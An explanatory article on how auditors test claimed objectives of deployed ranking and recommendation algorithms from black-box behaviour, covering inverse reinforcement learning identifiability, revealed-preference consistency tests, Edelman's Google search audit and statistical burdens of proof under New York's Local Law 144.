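# Testing Candidate Objectives of Deployed Algorithms Against Their Behaviour

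## What does it mean to test an objective instead of recovering it?

An algorithm audit systematically checks an algorithm against criteria set beforehand. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) count laws, industry standards and a company's own claims among those criteria. Many such claims concern a system's objective, the quantity that its choices supposedly maximize. A hotel-booking site may say that it orders offers by relevance, while its critics suspect that the fees it collects from hotels also affect the order. Auditors study such disputes on the deployed system, which is the algorithm in use with real users rather than a laboratory copy. They often have only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the code or the model weights (the numbers that a system learns in training).

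An auditor can try to recover the objective by working back from the behaviour to the one quantity behind it. Or the auditor can test a suspected objective by working out what the system would do if the suspicion were right, then looking for behaviour that conflicts with it. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, make a similar distinction, using the example of a flight-search site. Suppose the site declares that it ranks flights by cost. The auditor can turn the declaration into a rule that no flight may stand above a cheaper one, and send queries until a pair of flights breaks it, which is enough to refute the declaration. If no such pair turns up in N queries, the auditor can only estimate that violations occur in fewer than one query in N. Le Merrer and colleagues call this a Bobby audit, after the policeman who tours a district looking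 for badly parked cars.

If the site declares no objective, or says only that it ranks by "relevance", the auditor can do a Sherlock audit. The auditor collects many rankings, builds a local imitation of the algorithm and studies which factors (price, duration, layovers, airline) explain the order. This isn't quite the same as recovering an objective, since an imitation can reproduce a ranking without showing what its objective is. But it is similarly open-ended, and it needs far more interpretation than a search for one counterexample.

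Inverse reinforcement learning, a method used in robotics, tries to recover an objective directly. It searches for a reward function, a score for situations and actions, that would explain recorded behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed because several reward functions may lead to the same best behaviour. Economists would say that the reward is not identified. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines an unknown quantity in a model as identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Identifying an objective therefore means showing that the evidence fits that objective and no other. If the objective is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind will not change that.

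Lewbel also holds, rightly, that the study of identification logically comes before testing, but testing doesn't require that the data identify a single objective. A candidate objective, meaning one stated precisely enough to predict behaviour and put forward for testing, can conflict with the data even when several others fit them equally well. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) describes a learner who watches a robot move, rejects every objective under which some other movement would have scored higher, and keeps the rest. An auditor can test candidate objectives in the same way. The candidates that the evidence has not yet rejected form the surviving set.

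### Three hotel offers

In an invented example, an auditor tests two candidate objectives for a booking site. The first is that the site maximizes relevance to the user, and the second is that it maximizes relevance times the fee the hotel pays the site per booking. For one search, the site shows hotels A, B and C in that order. Their relevance is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each hotel pays a fee of 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so both candidates predict the order A, B, C. The auditor therefore can't reject either candidate from this page, no matter how many times they observe it.

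An intervention helps because it deliberately changes one input so that rival objectives predict different responses. With hotel B's cooperation, the auditor raises B's fee to 2 and changes nothing else. The table adds a third candidate, under which the fee counts only a little.

| Candidate objective | Scores of A, B, C with all fees at 1 | Scores of A, B, C with B's fee at 2 | First place after the change |
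|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | A |
| Relevance times fee | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.90, 1.60, 0.50 | B |
| Relevance plus 0.05 times fee | 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 | A |

If B jumps to the top, the auditor rejects relevance, and relevance plus 0.05 times fee along with it. Relevance times fee survives. It has company, though: relevance plus 0.2 times fee would also put B first, by 1.2 to 1.1, and so would a site that looked at nothing but the fee and used relevance to break ties. If A stays on top, the auditor rejects relevance times fee. Relevance survives, and so does the version with the small weight on fees. (If C came first, no candidate in the table would survive, and the auditor would have to look for an objective missing from the list or a mistake in the set-up.)

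The third kind of candidate has the form relevance plus *w* times fee. After the change, A scores 0.9 + *w* and B scores 0.8 + 2*w*, so B overtakes A only if *w* is above 0.1. Seeing A stay first therefore lets the auditor reject every weight above 0.1, but none below it. The auditor can then raise B's fee to 4. A weight of 0.05 would now put B ahead, 1.00 to 0.95, and if A still stays first, the auditor can reject every weight above about 0.033. Larger fees can rule out smaller weights, but no finite fee can leave pure relevance as the only candidate, because a small enough positive weight would still keep A first.

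The prediction follows from the candidate objective only if other conditions, called auxiliary assumptions, also hold. One is that nothing about B changed except its fee. If the hotel cut its room price the same afternoon, B may have become the more relevant offer.

### When the page varies by chance

A real site may randomize its rankings. If it swaps its top two offers at random in one page load out of ten to learn how users react, seeing B in first place once is not enough to reject the candidate objective, and the auditor needs a statistical test.

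The null hypothesis is the claim under test, in this case that the site ranks by relevance apart from the random swap, so that B comes first in 10% of loads whatever its fee. Before collecting data, the auditor decides to load the page 20 times and reject the hypothesis if B comes first at least five times. If the hypothesis is true and the loads are independent, about 4.3% of such tests will reject it. The significance level is the rate of false rejections the auditor will tolerate, usually 5% by convention. The auditor calculates the P value afterwards from the data. If B came first six times, the P value is about 0.011, which is the probability of B coming first six or more times under the null hypothesis.

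Power is the probability that a test rejects a false candidate objective, and it depends on how the site actually ranks. If the site always ranks by relevance times fee, B comes first in nine loads out of ten and the test will practically always reject relevance. But if the site uses the fee for only one visitor in eight and ranks by relevance for everyone else, B comes first in 20% of loads, and the 20-load test rejects relevance only 37% of the time. With 100 loads, and rejection when B comes first in 16 or more, power rises to about 87%. An auditor who ran only the 20-load test could truthfully report no conflict with relevance, even though the test was more likely than not to miss the use of the fee.

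Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against the two usual misreadings of P values. A large P value doesn't make the hypothesis true, since the same data would be unsurprising under many others. Three sightings of B in 20 loads are equally ordinary whether a site ranks by relevance or uses the fee for every eighth visitor. A small P value doesn't show whether the hypothesis or another assumption behind the calculation failed. They also describe the 95% confidence interval as the range of effect sizes whose tests give P values above 0.05, which makes it a kind of surviving set.

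So a test can count against a candidate objective but can't certify it. Cen and Alur find confusion on this point in the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and calls for enough data to make the audits "statistically significant". If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it does comply, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation of compliance.

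Some null hypotheses are much easier to specify than an objective. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests whether the language model behind a paid interface behaves exactly like the model the provider declares. The auditor has a full copy of the declared model and can draw as many samples from it as needed. An auditor testing whether an algorithm maximizes relevance has no such reference copy and has to derive predictions from the objective, which introduces most of the auxiliary assumptions.

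### "Maximizes", "consistent with" and "inconsistent with"

Suppose hotel A stayed first. The site's behaviour is then consistent with maximizing relevance, which only means that relevance is in the surviving set. Given the auxiliary assumptions, the behaviour is also inconsistent with maximizing relevance times fee. The evidence does not establish that the site maximizes relevance. These three claims sound alike and are easily confused in audit reports and press coverage.

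An auditor can say that a system maximizes X only after identifying that objective from the system's behaviour or inspecting its internals. On a strict reading, even identification from behaviour is not enough. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score well. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer in this sense because its designer did the searching.

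A finding that a system's behaviour is consistent with a candidate objective can be nearly uninformative. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, any system is perfectly consistent with an objective that awards 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. No test can refute such an objective, because it rules nothing out in advance. Consistency is worth reporting when the candidate was specified beforehand, yielded a risky prediction and passed a test with decent power.

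MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the degree of fit into a number. They construct, for a given objective, the behaviour to expect at each level of competence, with as much randomness as that level allows. They then measure how much better the best-fitting version predicts the system's choices than pure chance does. In their example a mouse can turn left or right and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. (So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since its choices are just as predictable.)

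Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that such a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure of a goal the system has. They add that it is hard to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. For example, the mouse might be pursuing this cheese, any cheese, or cheese it can eat now. The objection seems sound against the claim that a system has a particular goal. It is much weaker against the rejection of a candidate objective, which requires only that the behaviour conflict with that one stated candidate.

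The mouse example also shows that behaviour can be "inconsistent with X" even when X partly explains it. The mouse's first wrong turn rules out the candidate that it always does what gets it the cheese, but the cheese plainly affects where it goes. Similarly, an auditor who sees hotel B jump to the top can reject "maximizes relevance" without having shown that relevance plays no part. If the algorithm ranks hotels by relevance times fee, for example, relevance still counts for a good deal.

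### Purpose, training and behaviour

The word "objective" can also cause confusion, because it may refer to what the operator wants from the system, the quantity engineers used in training it, or the quantity that best describes what the deployed system does.

The operator's purpose is usually too remote to guide individual decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that ad revenue and user retention give an algorithm little help in picking a post for one person at one moment, so platforms rank by predicted engagement as a stand-in. The stand-in can change while the purpose presumably stays the same. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because optimizing for clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails.

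Netflix's new ranker, built on a large language model, shows the same gap. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft et al., 2026) gives the ranker's purpose as long-term member satisfaction. In training, the model learns mainly to give high scores to titles that members went on to watch at length or rate well, and separate reward models give more weight to engagements that seem to predict lasting use. The team added those weights because a model trained on raw viewing records might drift, for example by recommending binge-watching at the expense of discovery. In a four-week live test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the ranker improved the company's core metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain. This result shows that the ranker does better than its predecessor on that metric, but not that it maximizes satisfaction or anything else.

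A system's behaviour can also diverge from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the system may head for a door or for a red object.

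*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) provides a less hypothetical case, from the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. It compares three rankers for the shop's "similar items" display, one trained on clicks, one on additions to the cart and one on orders, with equal amounts of data. The test ran them for twelve days against a baseline without a dedicated ranking model. The ranker trained on orders raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as the one trained on clicks. The click-trained ranker didn't significantly raise clicks, apparently because the baseline already captured most of what clicks depend on. The shop also filtered out unavailable products and made small re-orderings for marketing reasons before shoppers saw any list. An outsider testing "maximizes predicted clicks" on the display with the click-trained ranker could correctly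 reject it, even though the engineers had trained that ranker to predict clicks.

Black-box tests examine how a deployed system behaves. Cen and Alur note that they can't reveal a developer's intentions, and that even full knowledge of the training procedure wouldn't settle how the system behaves, because the same procedure can produce quite different models. If hotel B's higher fee moves it to the top of the page, the auditor has learned that the fee affects the order of offers. The auditor would have to learn from documents and witnesses whether a manager wanted fees to count or an engineer put them into the training data.

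## Why can behaviour not single out one objective?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how much behaviour can reveal about a reward function. They usually model the system's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy gives the action the system takes in each state, or the probability of each action. An optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

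Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a list of inequalities. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much discounted reward as taking any alternative once and then following the policy. Every reward function that satisfies all the inequalities remains a candidate. A constant reward always satisfies them, because all policies earn the same under it and so every policy is optimal.

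An auditor can rule out a constant objective by hand, since it predicts nothing. Changes of unit are also harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh see no real difference between them. But the objectives that fit the behaviour usually also include some that a regulator or a customer would want to tell apart. Ng and Russell chose among the objectives that fit by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin, though this rule adds no evidence that the chosen objective is the right one.

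### Two objectives for one video app

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave a recipe for constructing rival objectives. Take a reward R and a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. Then add a term to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor. The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. The system gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later, and these amounts cancel after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the system can't change. This kind of change and multiplication by a positive number are the only ones that preserve the optimal policies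 in every environment.

In an invented example, a video app classes each viewer as casual or loyal and shows either a clip or a documentary. Viewers become casual after a clip and loyal after a documentary, whatever they were before. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potential is 0 for casual viewers and 6 for loyal ones.

| Viewer now | App shows | Viewer next | Retention reward | Added term | Recruitment reward |
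|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Clip | Casual | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Casual | Documentary | Loyal | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Loyal | Clip | Casual | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Loyal | Documentary | Loyal | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Under the retention reward, the app earns 3 whenever it keeps a loyal viewer and nothing for winning a new one. Under the recruitment reward, it earns 3 for winning a viewer and nothing for keeping one. These are different strategies, but the documentary is the best choice for every viewer under both. For a casual viewer, the documentary is worth 3 in the long run and the clip 2.5 under either reward. For a loyal viewer, the documentary is worth 6 and the clip 2.5 under the retention reward, while under the recruitment reward they are worth 0 and −3.5. The documentary therefore leads by the same amount under both rewards, 0.5 for a casual viewer and 3.5 for a loyal one, so no quantity of traffic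 logs from this app would be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

The retention and recruitment rewards lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the company cut the discount factor to 0.1, an app maximizing the retention reward would switch to clips for casual viewers, while one maximizing the recruitment reward would keep showing them documentaries. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) look for the specific reward rather than any reward that fits the behaviour, because only the specific one supports predictions about a changed environment.

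### What each model of behaviour leaves open

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the system chooses actions given its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the three most common models. The optimality model assumes the system takes only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes it takes every action sometimes and better ones more often, with odds that grow exponentially with long-run value. (A Boltzmann-rational version of the video app, at a standard noise setting, would show documentaries to 62% of casual and 97% of loyal viewers under either reward.) The maximal causal entropy model assumes the system maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness.

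For both of the noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a second operation, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if a documentary won over half of the casual viewers, a reward of 2 for each viewer won would produce the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for each documentary shown. An outsider couldn't tell whether the app was rewarded for winning viewers or for showing documentaries. Behaviour also doesn't constrain the rewards for things that never happen.

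Behaviour rules out fewer objectives if we assume that a system always chooses its best option than if we assume that its choices are noisy. If an app could show documentaries, clips or quizzes but always showed documentaries, we couldn't tell whether it ranked clips above quizzes. A noisy app would sometimes show the other two, and how often it showed each would be evidence of how it ranked them.

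Under the two noisy models, this ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the observer collected the data, because all the surviving rewards rank the possible policies in the same order there. But Skalse and Abate also prove that this guarantee fails if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change at all. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how much a system could lose under one by optimizing the other. After any such change, the surviving set always contains rewards at or arbitrarily near the maximum distance of 1.

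A small change in the discount factor can reverse the best policy because potentials can be as large as one likes. If loyal viewers have a potential of 600 instead of 6, the resulting reward still favours showing documentaries to everyone at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.51, the potential terms no longer cancel exactly, which leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 600 = 6 on every step that ends with a loyal viewer. This penalty outweighs anything in the retention reward, so the best policy becomes showing clips to everyone.

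The same calculation applies when an observer's behavioural model is slightly wrong. If the app plans with a discount factor of 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.51, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which is far enough to make the two nearly unrelated. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging how noisy a Boltzmann-rational system is, because the observer will still rank policies correctly. But the optimality model is not robust to any error.

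These are worst-case results, and a potential of 600 is contrived, but a cruder mistake can occur without a contrived example. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly assume the system is shortsighted. Under that assumption, the 62% from the noisy video app would mean that showing a casual viewer a documentary earns 0.5 more immediate reward than showing a clip. Under the retention reward, it earns 1 less.

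### Bad at one goal or good at another

So far we have assumed that the observer knows roughly how competent the system is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always outputting the same policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be chosen to fit the new behaviour too.

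The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does;
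- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to compute the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn that policy into each absurd pair. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward in any sensible explanation, and having the planner reverse it back before acting, gives another pair that fits just as well and is almost the same length. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that hates the goal but acts against its own preferences.

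Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to spell out human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than for wine. Their conjecture is about people, and a ranking algorithm that scores items and sorts them has a far simpler planner, which anyone who can read the code can check. Outsiders who can't read the code still have a practical problem. A booking site accused of ranking by fee can answer that it ranks by relevance but does so badly, and the rankings alone may not show which is true. Background knowledge about what businesses want and how engineers build rankers usually settles such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, meaning that they can't come from observing the agent alone.

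### The economists' consistency test

Economists met the same problem earlier when studying consumers. Paul Samuelson's revealed preference theory, from 1938, infers what consumers prefer from what they buy. A utility function gives each bundle of goods a score, and economists assume that the consumer buys the affordable bundle with the highest score. Purchases can't determine the scores, because any function that ranks the bundles in the same order predicts the same choices. A finite list of purchases doesn't fully determine even the order.

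Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem addresses the more modest question of when at least one well-behaved utility function fits the purchases. A purchase reveals a preference for bundle X over bundle Y if the consumer bought X when Y cost no more, and a strict preference if Y cost less. In its modern form, the theorem's condition is that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from X to Y, no purchase reveals a strict preference for Y over X. If the data meet this condition, a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all the purchases. Otherwise, no utility function under which more is better can fit them.

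Two purchases are enough to violate the condition. Suppose a program buys search ads and video ads, in thousands of views.

| Day | Price of search, video | Bought: search, video | Spent | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the program could have bought the other day's purchase and had 1 left over. An objective that increases with both kinds of ads and stays the same from day to day would therefore have to rank each purchase above the other, which is impossible. An auditor can reject every such objective, including those nobody has thought of. Inverse reinforcement learning would have to start by assuming that one of them exists.

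If the program had made the two purchases in the opposite order, it would have spent 4 each day, the other day's purchase would have cost 5, and there would be no cycle. Two objectives that would then fit are the product of the two quantities and the smaller of "search plus twice video" and "twice search plus video". But a purchase of 4 search ads and no video is worth nothing under the first objective and as much as either of the program's two purchases under the second. The purchases would pass Afriat's test, and both objectives would remain in the surviving set. The test also has no power unless prices vary in the right way. If only the budget had changed, and the program had always spent all of it, no pattern of purchases could have produced a cycle.

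### When several environments are enough

Theorists have also proved that rewards can sometimes be recovered, mostly when the observer sees behaviour under the same reward in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues note that with *n* states and *k* actions there are *n* × *k* rewards to find, but the policy gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The video app has four rewards and two independent probabilities. The *n* missing numbers are the long-run values of the states, which an observer can choose freely, like potentials. For the maximal causal entropy model, they prove that also observing behaviour under a second discount factor, or under a sufficiently different set of transition probabilities, determines the missing numbers and so the reward, up to a constant.

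*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines "sufficiently different" exactly. The two observed policies give a system of linear equations in the 2*n* unknown state values. If the system has rank 2*n* − 1, the reward is identified up to a constant. The video app meets this condition for any two different discount factors.

Amin and Singh allow the observer to design the environments. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, which reveals the best and the worst. Then they offer it a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. This recovers the agent's reward except for its units, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They concede that nobody has this much control in practice.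 They therefore also simulate an observer who can only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze where one square is worth 10 and five are worth 1. With the best single maze they tried, the inferred reward was still off by more than 5 on some square. They narrowed the possible rewards effectively by choosing a series of mazes, each to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible.

These successes depend on knowing the settings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines agents that share a reward but have unknown discount factors. In a toy problem with only two agents, whichever pair of discount factors an observer assumed, there was a reward that fit the behaviour perfectly and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks, so a unique answer can result from a wrong assumption about the discount factors.

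An outside auditor of a deployed system can meet some of the conditions. The auditor can repeat a query to estimate the probability of each response, and can vary inputs, as when hotel B raised its fee in the three-offer example. Changing a fee is roughly like adding a wall to the maze, because it changes the options but presumably not the objective. But the auditor can't set the system's discount factor and rarely knows it. The auditor also can't easily change the transition probabilities that matter. Scripted test accounts can respond to recommendations however the auditor likes, but a system that plans ahead probably relies on what it has learned from real users. The operator may also retrain the system between two observations, so that the observations no longer reflect the same reward. And the reward may depend on things that outsiders never see, such as profit margins.

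Testing a candidate objective requires less knowledge of the algorithm than identifying its true objective, because the auditor can include assumed values for unknown settings in the candidate. For example, "maximizes the retention reward with a discount factor of 0.5" gives definite predictions about the video app. If the app's behaviour conflicts with them, that counts against this combination of reward and discount factor, even if nobody knows the app's true discount factor.

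The most favourable case for the auditor is a ranker that scores each page by itself and doesn't look ahead. Its discount factor is effectively zero, so a potential only shifts the scores of all the options on a page by the same amount, and the auditor needs no model of how users will respond later. The auditor would normally have to learn from the company's documents or engineers whether a ranker works this way, because one that plans ahead can produce the same pages.

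## How is a claimed objective turned into a test it could fail?

To test the claim that a site ranks by relevance, an auditor has to decide what result would count against it. The auditor states the objective, lists rival objectives, finds an input for which they predict different behaviour, fixes a decision rule, calculates the test's power, intervenes and reports the outcome. The auditor has to fix the decision rule before seeing the data, because an auditor who looks first can nearly always find some rule under which the claim fails.

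### From a claim to a checkable prediction

Some claims can be tested almost word for word. Le Merrer and colleagues contrast two rules for a platform that children use. "If the declared age is below 9, do not show ads" is a predicate, a condition that a page either meets or breaks. "If the declared age is below 9, do not propose shocking videos" requires someone to judge what is shocking, so it is not a predicate. A Bobby audit, which searches for a single violation, needs a predicate. "Maximizes relevance" is more like the rule about shocking videos, so the auditor has to derive a checkable condition from it, such as that a hotel's fee should not change its position.

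An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect can start with a Sherlock audit, using each answer from the system to improve a local imitation of it (the surrogate model) and to choose the next query. Le Merrer and colleagues cite a study of Uber that recorded supply, demand, waiting times and prices through several smartphones. The study then fitted three regression models to predict the next five minutes' surge multiplier, the factor by which Uber raises fares at busy times.

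Fitting a surrogate usually takes far more queries than checking a predicate, and a finding from the surrogate is only a conjecture about the real system. The auditor can test the conjecture by turning it into a predicate and checking that with fresh queries. For example, if a surrogate of a flight-search site gave weight to the airline's name, the auditor could look for a competitor's flight that was cheaper and faster than one of the favoured airline's but ranked below it. American Airlines' reservation system SABRE used to show this kind of bias by putting competitors' flights on the second page of results.

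### Edelman's comma test

In *Hard-Coding Bias in Google "Algorithmic" Search Results*, Edelman (2010) tested Google's assurance that it did not manually change its results. He disclosed that he consulted for several of Google's competitors. When users searched for a stock ticker such as CSCO or a condition such as acne, the most prominent links led to Google Finance or Google Health, although neither was a leading site in its field. The ordinary ranking algorithm might have put them there because google.com's good reputation carried over to Google's smaller services, or staff might have specified by hand that these links should come first for certain search terms. Both explanations predict the same page for "acne", so that search alone could not test Google's claim.

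To test whether the ranking algorithm or a hand-compiled list had placed the Google links, Edelman added a comma to the query. A trailing comma changed the core results of ordinary searches little or not at all, so links placed by the algorithm should have remained, while a hand-compiled list might well omit "acne,". The Google links disappeared for both "CSCO," and "acne,". Edelman also tested the terms in Google's own index of health topics. Each of the 2,642 terms, typed exactly, brought up Google Health at the very top, but slight variations such as "my acne" or "a sore throat" brought up no Google Health links, even though a site that ranks first in the ordinary results for one term usually also ranks well for close variants.

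This is strong evidence that the ordinary ranking did not place the links, but the case for deliberate favouritism is weaker. Search Engine Roundtable's *Are Google's One Box Results Unethical?* (2010) objected to Edelman's evidence and treated the links as "One Box" results, special boxes that Google adds to the ordinary listings. A program that shows a box only when the query exactly matches a listed term would also fail the comma test. Ordinary results were also a poor comparison for such boxes because, as Edelman himself noted, boxes with maps, products or videos often varied from search to search.

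An exact-match list is consistent with maximizing relevance, since people who type "acne" may well want a health summary. Two of Edelman's other findings are more direct evidence about the objective. A search for "patent 9999999", a number patent lawyers use as a placeholder, produced a top link to Google Patents that led only to an error message. In 2007, Marissa Mayer, one of Google's first twenty employees, told a conference that when Google launched its finance site, "we did put the Google link first", and that this had been Google's policy since then.

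### Who has to prove what

Edelman hardly needed a statistical decision rule, because the Health links always appeared for one version of a query and never for the other. Most audits give messier results. Cen and Alur propose a general form for them. Let f be the algorithm and g a function that measures how far f exceeds what a requirement allows, so that f complies exactly when g(f) ≤ 0. If a hiring tool may select two groups at rates no more than η apart, then

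g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

A claimed objective fits this form once the auditor has derived a prediction from it. For example, a hypothetical booking site says it ranks hotels by relevance, so the auditor predicts that raising a hotel's fee won't move it up. The auditor runs 100 searches and doubles the fee of one hotel in each, allowing for the hotel to move up by coincidence in 5% of searches. Then g(f) is the site's true rate of such moves minus 0.05.

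The auditor can only estimate that rate, so the test has to start from a presumption. If the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0, the auditor presumes compliance and needs strong evidence to find a violation. If the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0, the auditor presumes non-compliance and the site needs strong evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur liken the choice to a legal presumption, which settles who bears the burden of proof, the duty to produce enough evidence or lose. At the 5% significance level, the two presumptions give these verdicts:

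| Searches in which the hotel moved up, out of 100 | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Site passes | Site passes |
| 2 to 9 | Site passes | Site fails |
| 10 or more | Site fails | Site fails |

Anywhere from two to nine moves, the verdict depends entirely on the presumption.

Cen and Alur judge a decision rule by its false positive rate, the probability of finding a violation when the algorithm complies, and its true positive rate, or power, the probability of finding one when it doesn't. If the auditor presumes compliance and requires ten moves to find a violation, the false positive rate is below 3%, and the true positive rate is about 94% for a site where the fee moves the hotel in 15% of searches. The ideal rule, called the uniformly most powerful test, has the highest true positive rate of all rules with an acceptable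 false positive rate. For some problems, no such rule exists.

Neither rate is meaningful without a model, which for Cen and Alur is a set of assumptions about how the algorithm and its inputs generate the evidence. The figures for the booking site are based on the assumption that the 100 searches are independent draws from all the searches people make there. If the auditor had typed 100 near-identical searches for hotels in Lisbon, those searches might have provided only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

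Using the wrong statistical model can hide a result completely. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) reanalysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, all for the same imaginary driver and car but at different zip codes. An insurer's algorithm always returns the same price for the same input, so the usual formulas, which treat departures from the fitted line as random noise, don't apply. One of the tests compares two regressions on the same quotes to check whether an area's risk figure is standing in for race. The standard method, which treats the two regressions as independent, found no significant result for any insurer. With the corrected formula, the result was significant for all 34, and for 16 of them the effect also exceeded the minimum size Huang and Hooker had set.

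### "Statistically significant" in Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify how much data an audit needs. The Rules of the City of New York require employers to use historical data from the tool's use, but allow test data, which may be synthetic, if there is too little history for "a statistically significant bias audit", a phrase they do not define. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that it "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance".

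The audits must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.8. Tested against the null hypothesis that the tool selects both sexes at the same rate, this difference is not significant (P is about 0.16). With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, it would be highly significant.

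No significance test can confirm its null hypothesis, so the rule, read literally, would let an employer with a perfectly even-handed tool rely on test data for ever. The drafters presumably meant to require a large enough sample. That seems to be the sense in one of the rule's examples, which describes an employer with "statistically significant data" from three years of use, regardless of what the data show. But the necessary sample size depends on the disparity the audit should be able to detect, which the rule doesn't specify. Gerchick and colleagues note that the law also sets no passing threshold for the impact ratio.

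Cen and Alur add that if auditors presume compliance, employers benefit from releasing as little historical data as possible, because the law doesn't fix the period the data must cover. The rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex where it is missing. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits and found that including applicants whose race or sex was missing could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8.

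### Passing by a stated margin

A company can use an equivalence test to demonstrate compliance. The null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as a stated margin, and the company passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. For a test at the 5% level, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the disparity and checks that the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides. The method comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two versions of a medicine are equivalent.

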